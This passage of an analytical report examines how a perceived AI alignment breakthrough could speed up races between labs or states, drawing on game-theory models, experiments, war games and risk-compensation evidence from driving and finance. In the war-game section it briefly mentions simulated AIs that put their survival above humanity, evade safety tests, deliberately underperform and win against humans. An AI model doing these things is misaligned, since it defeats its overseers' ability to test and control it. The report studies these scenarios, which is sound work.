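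The lower cutoff is the same expression, (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down alone gives up the whole effect of its own progress, α, and its rival does not slow down in return. Above this cutoff, the hazard is so high that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so racing cannot be an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both patterns are equilibria, and the firms face a trust dilemma.

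### What a breakthrough does to the cutoffs

In an invented example with time measured in years, α = 0.30, β = 0.20, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, so α − β = 0.10. The lower cutoff is 0.05 and the upper cutoff is 0.15.

| Case | Hazard λ0 | Safety speed g | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.08 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 0.05 and 0.15 | Both |
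| Danger falls | 0.03 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 0.05 and 0.15 | Racing only |
| Danger falls and safety work speeds up | 0.03 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 0.02 and 0.06 | Both |
| Safety work speeds up | 0.08 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 0.02 and 0.06 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.08, the firms do better by pacing than by racing. If a result cuts the hazard to 0.03, they do better by racing, and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that had been running no risk now face a 26 percent chance of disaster over ten years. If the same result also raises the speed of safety work to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls to 0.02 and the firms again do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing, so a result that makes the frontier less dangerous works against it.

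The effect of a breakthrough therefore depends on what kind of result it is. A method that makes an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster mainly lowers λ0, while better tools for alignment research mainly raise g. A finding that today's techniques are good enough for much stronger systems raises the threshold in one jump. Firms that had been pacing would then be below the threshold, and would race up to it at no risk before slowing down again. With g at 0.5, a jump worth one year of full-speed progress would take them two years to use up, because the threshold keeps rising in the meantime. A government that sprints after a breakthrough might believe it is in this position.

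Firms that prefer pacing at the threshold may not prefer it far above the threshold. With the first row's numbers, two firms at the same level would accept a pause of up to about 2.3 years to let safety catch up. They would rather race on than wait longer, because the hazard continues during the pause and profits don't grow.

A partial breakthrough can also weaken an agreement without making racing the better outcome. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms whose internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time until they deploy it. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival responds. In their example, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about 3.1 years when the hazard is 0.08. When the hazard is 0.06, pacing is still better than racing, but the longest sustainable delay is only about one year. A government would need much better intelligence about its rival to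 maintain the same agreement.

The firms in the racing-only case are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better by racing together. This result assumes that both profit from equal progress, which fits rival states less well. If states care almost entirely about relative position, β is nearly as large as α. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.29, the lower cutoff is 0.005 and the upper one is still 0.15. Cutting the hazard from 0.08 to 0.03 then changes nothing important, because at both levels pacing together pays more and mutual racing remains an equilibrium. For such states, trust may matter more than a moderate change in the danger.

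### Trust and slow detection

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a starker race, in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops and can never restart. The hazard comes from development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further has fallen to the level of the hazard. If the hazard is lower at every level of technology, that point comes at a more advanced level.

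This need not make the world safer. Suppose each extra unit of technology raises a firm's profit at a constant rate of 0.5, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^(0.4) per unit. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, by which point the accumulated chance of disaster is 53 percent. If a safety result halves the hazard at every level, the firms continue until it reaches 0.5 again, and the chance of disaster rises to 63 percent. Safety progress can instead reduce the chance of disaster if the gains from further technology diminish quickly. In another of the paper's examples, where the gain starts at 2 and decays with each step, the same halving cuts the chance of disaster from 37 to 29 percent, although the firms still go further than before. Whether safety progress backfires could depend mostly on how fast the rewards of more capable AI diminish, which nobody knows.

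If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, stopping first is risky. When detection is too slow, endless racing becomes self-enforcing and disaster is eventually certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a constant hazard of 1, cooperation is possible with an average detection lag of up to 15 time units. By their formula, a hazard of 0.6 reduces this limit to 7. Cooperation therefore requires faster monitoring when the technology is safer, as it did with hidden deployment.

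In an extension of the model, a firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With an average detection lag of two time units, high trust begins at 17 percent. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, it begins at 38 percent.

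A government that was certain it could control its AI would behave much like the crazy type, because it would see no danger that could make stopping worthwhile. A rival that suspects the government has convinced itself of this has reason to expect such behavior, even if it thinks the government is rational.

Slightly better monitoring could be worse than poor monitoring when firms have very little trust in each other. If each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, shortening the average monitoring lag below about 2.3 units eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop. Cooperation returns only when the lag is below about 0.6 units. This result is for one set of parameters.

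### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns dates to the race, whereas the models discussed so far use abstract units. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

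In the main scenario, racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would cut research to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months, and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to race at that speed. Only the 69 months and the 6 percent are results, and they depend on the inputs.

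The gap arises because a racing lab requires a larger safety gain before it will wait. It accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, while a cut of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize. The rest arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

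Gan also varies how much safety knowledge a month of research produces. This is the closest his model comes to an alignment breakthrough.

| Productivity of safety research | Computing power that racing labs put into capability research | Catastrophe risk if labs stayed at 50% | Catastrophe risk when they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the main scenario | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| Main scenario | 50% | 75% | 75% |
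| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% |

In this model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, and the extra speed cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Risk still falls substantially, a more reassuring result than those of the two-team and two-state examples. Labs also race faster when safety research becomes less productive, so they are slowest at intermediate levels of productivity. When safety work achieves little, a month of delay reduces risk only slightly, and when it achieves a great deal, little hazard remains for another month to remove.

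If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule cuts it to about 4 percent. That removes 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 when the chance is 75 percent. Gan resets the contest in the 25 percent case so that the labs still race at 50 percent, which means the comparison cannot show how they would respond to learning that the danger was lower. The other numbers suggest that they would speed up. One more month of delay cuts the hazard by 0.017 at 25 percent, far below the 0.083 the labs would demand if the contest stayed as fierce as in the main scenario. Even the common rule allows twelve times as much capability research at 25 percent as at 75.

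In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord does not slow the race in this model because it leaves every lab free to choose its speed. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would put the remainder into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4 percent. If only one lab slowed to the coordinated pace, the reduction in risk would be 27 percent of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

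The labs in Gan's model already know the hazard, so they learn nothing from an audit. In practice, the main value of an audit might be to show a lab that its system is more dangerous than it thought.

### If the estimate is wrong

Most of these models assume that the players know the hazard and agree on it. A perceived breakthrough is worrying because that assumption might fail. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before to show what happens if the players in each model share a mistaken belief about the hazard.

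| Model | Mistaken belief | Risk with a correct estimate | Risk the players expect | Risk they run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, two uninformed teams | A result has halved the danger at every level of precaution | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Stafford and colleagues, low enmity | The most powerful version has a 16% risk; it is really 21% | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, over ten years | The hazard is 0.03; it is really 0.08 | 0% | 26% | 55% |
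| *Racing to Ruin*, undiminished gains | The hazard starts at 0.1; it really starts at 0.2 | 53% | 63% | 86% |
| Gan | Safety research is 1.5 times as productive as it is | 75% | 59% | about 80% |

In the first four models, the players knowingly accept more risk than before, so some of the damage would occur even if they were right about the safety progress, and being wrong adds to it. In Gan's model, the labs were already racing so hard that a false belief increases the danger by only about five points, but it leads them to underestimate the danger by about 20 points.

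Pacing does not protect firms that misjudge where the threshold is. If they wrongly think a result has raised it, they race to the imagined threshold and then advance carefully along it, above the real one. With a constant hazard of 0.08 a year, their chance of disaster over ten years is 55 percent, the same as if they had raced throughout.

One overconfident player can be enough to make both sides race. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example believes the hazard is 0.03 and races, while the other correctly believes it is 0.08. The second firm's best response is still to race, because it would slow down alone only if it thought the hazard was above the upper cutoff of 0.15. Its more accurate estimate does not help unless it can persuade the first firm.

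*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) contains one of the few models in which players disagree. Competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and some think safety is cheaper to achieve than others do. Players who think it is cheap see less need to spend on it. Helping the more worried player usually makes a disaster less likely if that player is much more worried than its competitor, but often makes one more likely if it is only somewhat more worried. Everyone in the model knows what the others believe and nobody changes their mind, so the model cannot show whether evidence or warnings would correct a false belief.

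The models also leave out much of what distinguishes a contest between states from one between firms. Gan models profit-maximising firms, as do Fudenberg and Koh, who think their results might extend to the United States and China. A firm that loses a race loses revenue, while a state might fear for its survival. Stafford and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both model states, but they represent that fear only as a number for enmity and assume that losing is never worse than a shared disaster.

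None of these models includes sabotage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat against a firm that breaks ranks is that its rival will start racing too. This threat weakens as the hazard falls, because a mutual race is then less unpleasant. The threat of sabotage need not weaken in the same way. If sabotage ended racing firms' profits at a constant rate, it would enter the formula just as the hazard does. After a breakthrough that cut the hazard to 0.03 a year, sabotage at a rate of 0.02 a year would be enough to make joint pacing worth as much as joint racing again. Real sabotage would more often delay a project than end it, so the required rate might be quite different.

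## Experiments and war games on racing and risk

The race models assume that competitors respond to danger according to their payoffs, which real people may not do. Researchers have studied volunteers and role-players in simulated races and crises, but no published study or game appears to have given players a solution to alignment. The evidence therefore covers only separate steps of the argument, such as whether people cut more corners when the risk is lower.

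### An AI race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people, 44 percent of them from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more right away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and tied companies split the prize.

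Only a company that won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the company had played unsafely multiplied by a fixed maximum, which was 60 percent for some pairs and 90 percent for others. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum of 10 percent.

The rules imply the following expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

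| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 60 or 90 percent, a player who expects a safe rival does best by staying safe, as in a trust dilemma. At 10 percent, unsafe development gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Players who calculated their payoffs and stuck to one choice should therefore behave similarly at 60 and 90 percent, but very differently at 10 percent.

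The volunteers behaved the same at 90 and 60 percent risk, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that the higher risk would make people more careful. The typical player in the 10 percent group chose unsafe development more often, but the difference was not statistically significant from the second round on. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by having each player choose among gambles, did not predict behaviour either.

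One reason may be that players could switch between safe and unsafe play at any time, and a little unsafe play was lucrative at every level of risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. Its expected payoff is 109 units if the maximum risk is 10 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safely, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter with each step of lead, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just made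 an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the odds did not fall with a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

If governments behaved like these volunteers, a modest fall in perceived risk would change little by itself. The danger would come from the first state to speed up because of it, since its rival would respond to that whatever it thought of the risk. But the experiment doesn't test this closely. No player's risk fell during a race, and the players knew the exact odds, so they never had to judge whether a reported fall in risk was real. A setback also hurt only the company responsible, whereas a loss of control could ruin both sides. And a breakthrough might cut a government's estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, which is lower than any risk the volunteers faced.

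### Role-playing an AI crisis

War games are less controlled than experiments but give a fuller picture of how events might unfold. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act for the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators, who have overseen 43 games, report that races tend to be destabilising and that players often reach international agreements which then come under strain. These lessons rest on the facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison, so they help show what can go wrong but are poor evidence of how often it would.

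Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the game closest to this report's question six times at RAND and describe it in *Infinite Potential*. The players advised the American president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

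Players who thought the danger to humanity mattered less than falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. We would expect this pattern if fear of losing control holds states back. But the comparison is between different people, and those less worried about AI risk may already have been hawkish about China before the games. The games do not show that a reassuring research result would have made the cautious players more hawkish.

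The players also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, as a government would have to judge a claim that alignment was solved. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. That is worrying because the government would check the claim through those procedures.

Beliefs about alignment matter more directly in a game run by the AI Futures Project. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes about a dozen people playing roles that include the American president and the AI itself. Each half-hour round represents a few months. The person playing the AI rolls dice to determine its values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. The other players do not necessarily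 know the result, so they can be wrong about whether the AI is aligned.

In war games, players have misjudged AI alignment in both directions. In one run, American labs' safety tests missed a power-seeking AI because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided anyway. In another, the AI was aligned, but its own side did not know this and was horrified when it announced that it was deliberately underperforming.

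Two runs also differed in which government feared losing control of AI. In one, a competent American administration was afraid and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was afraid and the United States was not, and the AIs won easily. China had too little computing power to bargain with, could not win over even its economic partner Brazil, and had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. These runs fit the idea that restraint depends on the leading country being afraid, and that a worried rival cannot easily make up for a leader who is not. But each run was a single game whose outcome depended partly on dice rolls and on how fast the organisers assumed AI would advance.

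At the other extreme, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in the same *Infinite Potential* series, report on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Comparing these runs with the race with China would not isolate the effect of fear, because the scenarios differ in almost everything else. A proper test would run one crisis twice with the same kind of players, and only one version would include a credible briefing that the AI is controllable.

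### Confidence and the decision to attack

Psychologists and political scientists have studied a related link between confidence in winning and willingness to fight. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe a war game that some of them published in 2006, in which people at networked computers played political leaders in a dispute. Before playing, each person predicted how they would rank among all the participants. Men overestimated their chances and women did not, and more overconfident people were more likely to attack.

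The later study tested whether the link would hold in more realistic crises. In it, 130 men, mostly students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, acted as president in three crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban and a possible coup in Latin America. In each crisis they chose to concede, negotiate or attack, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. They attacked in 34 percent of cases and negotiated in 56 percent.

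More confident men chose more aggressive policies, but the correlation was weak (0.19). It was not statistically significant in the hijacking scenario, and it nearly disappeared when Republicans and Democrats were analyzed separately. Because the crises were invented, nobody can say whose confidence was excessive. The men also rated their chances while choosing a policy, so some may have become more confident to justify a decision to attack.

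Neither experiment tested the effect of raising participants' confidence, as a breakthrough would raise a government's. Both also measured people's confidence that they would beat an opponent, whereas a breakthrough would affect a government's confidence that it can control its own AI. The 2006 result is still relevant to a race, because a state that sprints must believe both that it can control the AI and that it can win, but it is at most suggestive about the belief in control.

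### Whether officials judge better than volunteers

Trained officials make such errors too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a test in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. Being less certain in every judgement would have improved the scores of 96 percent of the officials. They were roughly as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys.

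The officials believed false statements more often than they rejected true ones. Statements that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points, compared with a gap of 33 points for statements they considered very likely. If this tendency carries over to AI, advisers might be too easily persuaded that a control method works, and it might help to also ask them how likely it is to fail.

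These were quick answers to a survey, and a decision about superintelligence would presumably get more thought. Slower professional work has a mixed record. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites one study in which 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious, and another in which 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. It also reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced the surveyed officials' overconfidence. The survey included no Chinese officials, and a belief that superintelligence can be controlled could arise in Beijing as easily as in Washington.

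So the choice of volunteers is probably not the main weakness of the laboratory evidence, at least for overconfidence. But the volunteers have no institution around them. A government has rival agencies, technical staff and leaders who answer for failure, and these could correct a mistaken belief or entrench it. War games come closer to these conditions, but the players know that nobody will die. Officials are at least willing to take part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Those exercises concerned criminals using an AI system for cyberattacks, but the same format could test how officials react to a claim of control.

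### How the players compare with the models

The experiment matches the formal models most closely on imitation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms in a trust dilemma do best by matching each other, and the volunteers tended to copy their rivals. Trailing players also sometimes took extra risks, much like a lagging firm that races to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, find that states may stop racing when they learn that they are far apart. The experiment is a weak test of that finding because a safe player lost only half a step per round to an unsafe rival, so few could have fallen too far behind to catch up.

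The models and the experiment differ more clearly on sensitivity to danger. In the models, a moderate cut in the hazard can switch everyone from restraint to racing. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies in their own game and found that at 90 percent risk the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the rival, while at 60 percent it was better to start unsafe. The volunteers showed no such switch. In the version of the model that best fitted their behaviour, higher payoffs had only a very weak influence on choices. Real decision-makers may therefore move towards racing gradually as their fear declines, rather than all at once. That would leave more time to notice the change, although a government with professional analysts might respond to payoffs more sharply than volunteers playing for small sums.

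The models' assumption that players know the danger looks even worse. If officials are as overconfident about AI as they are about world affairs, the cases in which players misjudge the danger are more realistic than those in which they judge it correctly.

Sabotage is harder to compare, since most race models leave it out. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In the game that Predd and colleagues ran, however, how seriously players considered measures that might destabilise relations with China depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of reaching AGI first would be. If Chinese officials reason the same way, an American breakthrough in control would be most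 likely to provoke sabotage when it also convinced them that the American lead was about to become permanent.

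## Risk compensation in road safety and finance

In the laboratory races and war games, the danger to players never fell partway through. On the roads, danger has fallen repeatedly as governments required seat belts and manufacturers fitted better brakes, and researchers have argued for fifty years about whether drivers responded by taking more risk. Banks and investors had a similar experience with insurance and risk models. None of these cases involves a race between states, but they show how people behave when something dangerous starts to seem safer.

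### The theory and its strong form

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that American car-safety rules of the 1960s had not reduced road deaths. The rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died without the rules. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents causing only property damage had increased.

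*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews this research and sets out Peltzman's explanation, which treats risk as the price of driving faster. A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill, so the driver speeds up. Most drivers will keep part of the extra safety, much as someone whose rent falls usually saves part of the difference, but the theory does not predict how much. Peltzman's finding that the rules saved no lives overall therefore came from data, and other researchers soon contested it.

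The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called risk homeostasis. In his view, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, as a thermostat keeps a house at a set temperature. If so, safety devices have no lasting effect on accident rates unless they change the target. *Accident Models* (2011), in the ILO's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as today's. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so each runs the same risk as before. Fewer people quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. The increase in new smokers is the part that resembles a sprint, because fear had kept these people from smoking.

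Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, offers a simple way to compare such claims:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes their behaviour

If f is 0, people don't react to a safety measure. If f is −0.3, a measure that should cut deaths by 10 percent cuts them by 7 percent. At −1 the reaction cancels the whole gain, as Wilde predicts, and below −1 the measure makes things worse. Evans, a traffic safety researcher and a fierce critic of Wilde, sorted 24 comparisons on this scale and found examples ranging from larger gains than expected to measures that made things worse. He considered this enough to reject risk homeostasis, since most values of f were not −1.

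He also pointed out that American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, which a constant target for risk cannot easily explain. Wilde's supporters answer that deaths per head of population have not fallen in the same way, because people travel much further. This defence works only if extra travel counts as a form of risk-taking, which is partly reasonable but makes the theory very hard to refute.

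### When the protection was real

The most rigorous field test took place at a taxi company in Munich. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. One analysis of German crash data had predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without the brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

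Random assignment matters because cautious or reckless drivers might otherwise choose the better brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions. In a later year the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl suggest, among other explanations, that drivers paid less attention because they felt safer and that they overestimated what the brakes could do. Evans notes that the additional crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so total harm probably fell, though by less than engineers expected.

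Researchers elsewhere found similar behaviour. Taxi drivers in Oslo with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. An Australian analysis of police reports from 1987 to 1998 found fewer collisions between vehicles but more cars running off the road, with no net change.

Seat belts seem to have had much less effect on how people drive. Most studies test for an effect by counting deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's belt cannot protect. If belted drivers become careless, more of these people should die. Early results suggested that more did. After Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983, a statistical analysis found 23 percent fewer casualties among car drivers, but 8 percent more deaths among pedestrians and 13 percent more among cyclists. The researchers did not attribute all of the increase to risk compensation,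 because other things had also changed.

Some later studies used the rate at which people wore belts, but people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so high belt use can go together with many deaths even if belts make nobody careless. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) addresses this problem by looking only at changes in belt use that resulted from new laws, using data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. When Cohen and Einav repeated the earlier method, the apparent evidence of careless driving returned, which suggests that the method had produced it.

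They also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. A safety measure can therefore save fewer lives than predicted even if nobody drives more recklessly. Anderson, Liang and Sabia extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). They found that laws letting police stop a car because someone is unbelted cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. In most versions of the analysis, deaths outside cars did not change, but a few showed the rise that risk compensation predicts.

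Racing drivers are a useful comparison because they compete, and because their cars, tracks and weather vary much less than those of ordinary drivers. The economists Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied accident records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, for 1972 to 1993. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* quotes their estimate that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. Sobel told Insurance Journal in 2007 that safer cars would therefore bring more accidents but fewer injuries. If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, the extra recklessness cancelled a little under a fifth of the protection.

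The table places these results and two of the formal race models on Evans's scale. The values are rough, and Evans thought the evidence was usually too uncertain for exact numbers.

| Case | Evidence | Approximate f |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Evans's judgement from several studies | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| NASCAR | Accident records | −0.2 |
| Gan's racing AI labs | Formal model | −0.26 to −0.34 |
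| Drivers pulling out in front of an oncoming car, after a switch to better acceleration | Experiment on private roads | −0.7 |
| Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis, number of crashes | Randomised trial | −1 |
| Armstrong and colleagues' two teams, when a result halves the danger | Formal model | −3 |

The measured cases mostly lie between 0 and −1, so real protection usually leaves people safer. The worst result in the table comes from a model and depends on competitors gaining a great deal from each precaution they drop. The road evidence is not a good reason to dismiss that model, because few drivers gain that much from dropping precautions.

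### Deposit insurance and other people's money

In finance, one party often takes extra risk while another bears the losses. Economists call this moral hazard, which Vrolix defines as one party having both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another. The standard case is deposit insurance, in which a government fund repays savers if their bank fails. This insurance removes savers' reason to leave a bank that gambles, so the bank can raise money cheaply however it invests.

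Federal deposit insurance did protect banks, but it also contributed to large losses half a century later. More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before it took effect, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934, its first year. In 1980 Congress raised the insured amount from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and lawmakers then let savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, make riskier investments. Many of these associations were already insolvent, so their owners had little left to lose. They could gamble on commercial property in the hope of saving the association, knowing that the insurance fund would pay if the gamble failed. More than 1,000 associations failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.

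The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where regulation and legal institutions were weak. Demirgüç-Kunt, Deniz Anginer and Min Zhu later found that generous insurance was associated with riskier banks in the years before the 2008 crisis and with more stable banks during it. Much of the outcome seems to depend on supervision. A government in an AI race has no supervisor, but it would suffer along with others if it lost control of its AI.

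### When people only believed in the protection

A false alignment breakthrough would resemble a safety measure that does nothing, or one that stops working just when people need it. In the road research, the closest example of the first kind is the painted pedestrian crossing. A five-year American study compared 400 marked crossings with 400 unmarked ones. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians at the marked crossings and 31 at the unmarked ones. After adjusting for the number of people crossing, the risk at marked crossings was still about twice as high. Evans attributes this to pedestrians feeling safer at marked crossings even though drivers were no more careful there.

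Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, can fail when drivers most need it. The early systems tested in two studies could not detect stationary objects. In a Swedish simulator study, drivers using the system braked too late for a stationary queue and collided with it more often than unassisted drivers did, even though the researchers had told them about the limitation. In a British study, four of twelve drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. The drivers had seen it handle ordinary traffic and trusted it to handle other situations too. A government that had watched an AI follow orders for a year could make the same mistake by trusting a much more capable successor.

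People may take more risk even when the protection has nothing to do with the danger. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told volunteers they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The volunteers with helmets scored higher on a laboratory test of risk-taking in which a helmet could not protect them. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. Such priming effects have often failed to replicate, so the result is weak evidence.

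The larger examples come from finance. Portfolio insurance, which became popular with American pension funds in the 1980s, was a trading rule meant to limit losses on shares. As prices fell, the fund would sell stock-index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller in a falling market. The rule appealed to funds partly because they could hold more shares without accepting a larger possible loss. It worked as long as somebody would buy the futures at close to the current price.

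By October 1987 portfolio insurance covered at least $60 billion of shares. When the market began to fall, the insured funds all tried to sell at once, and on 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day. A presidential commission under the banker Nicholas Brady concluded that this automatic selling had made the collapse worse. The economist Richard Roll objected that 19 of 23 major markets fell by more than 20 percent that month, including many where portfolio insurance was rare. Whether or not the selling deepened the crash, many funds could not sell at the prices their protection assumed. Because the method was sound for one fund acting alone but not for many acting together, a small trial could not have exposed the problem.

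Before 2008, banks relied on a different kind of false protection. They pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, with the bottom layers absorbing the first losses. They then pooled weaker layers from many such deals and divided those again, into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The top layer was safe only if the mortgages did not all default together. The models treated that as very unlikely, partly because their data came from years without a nationwide fall in house prices. Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, put the chance that a top-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12 percent, but about 28 percent of them did, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*.

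Credit derivatives added a second layer of apparent safety. The insurer AIG sold contracts that promised to pay if such securities defaulted, and European banks used its protection on other loans to reduce the capital they had to hold. When house prices fell, AIG could not meet its obligations, and in September 2008 the American government rescued it with an initial $85 billion loan.

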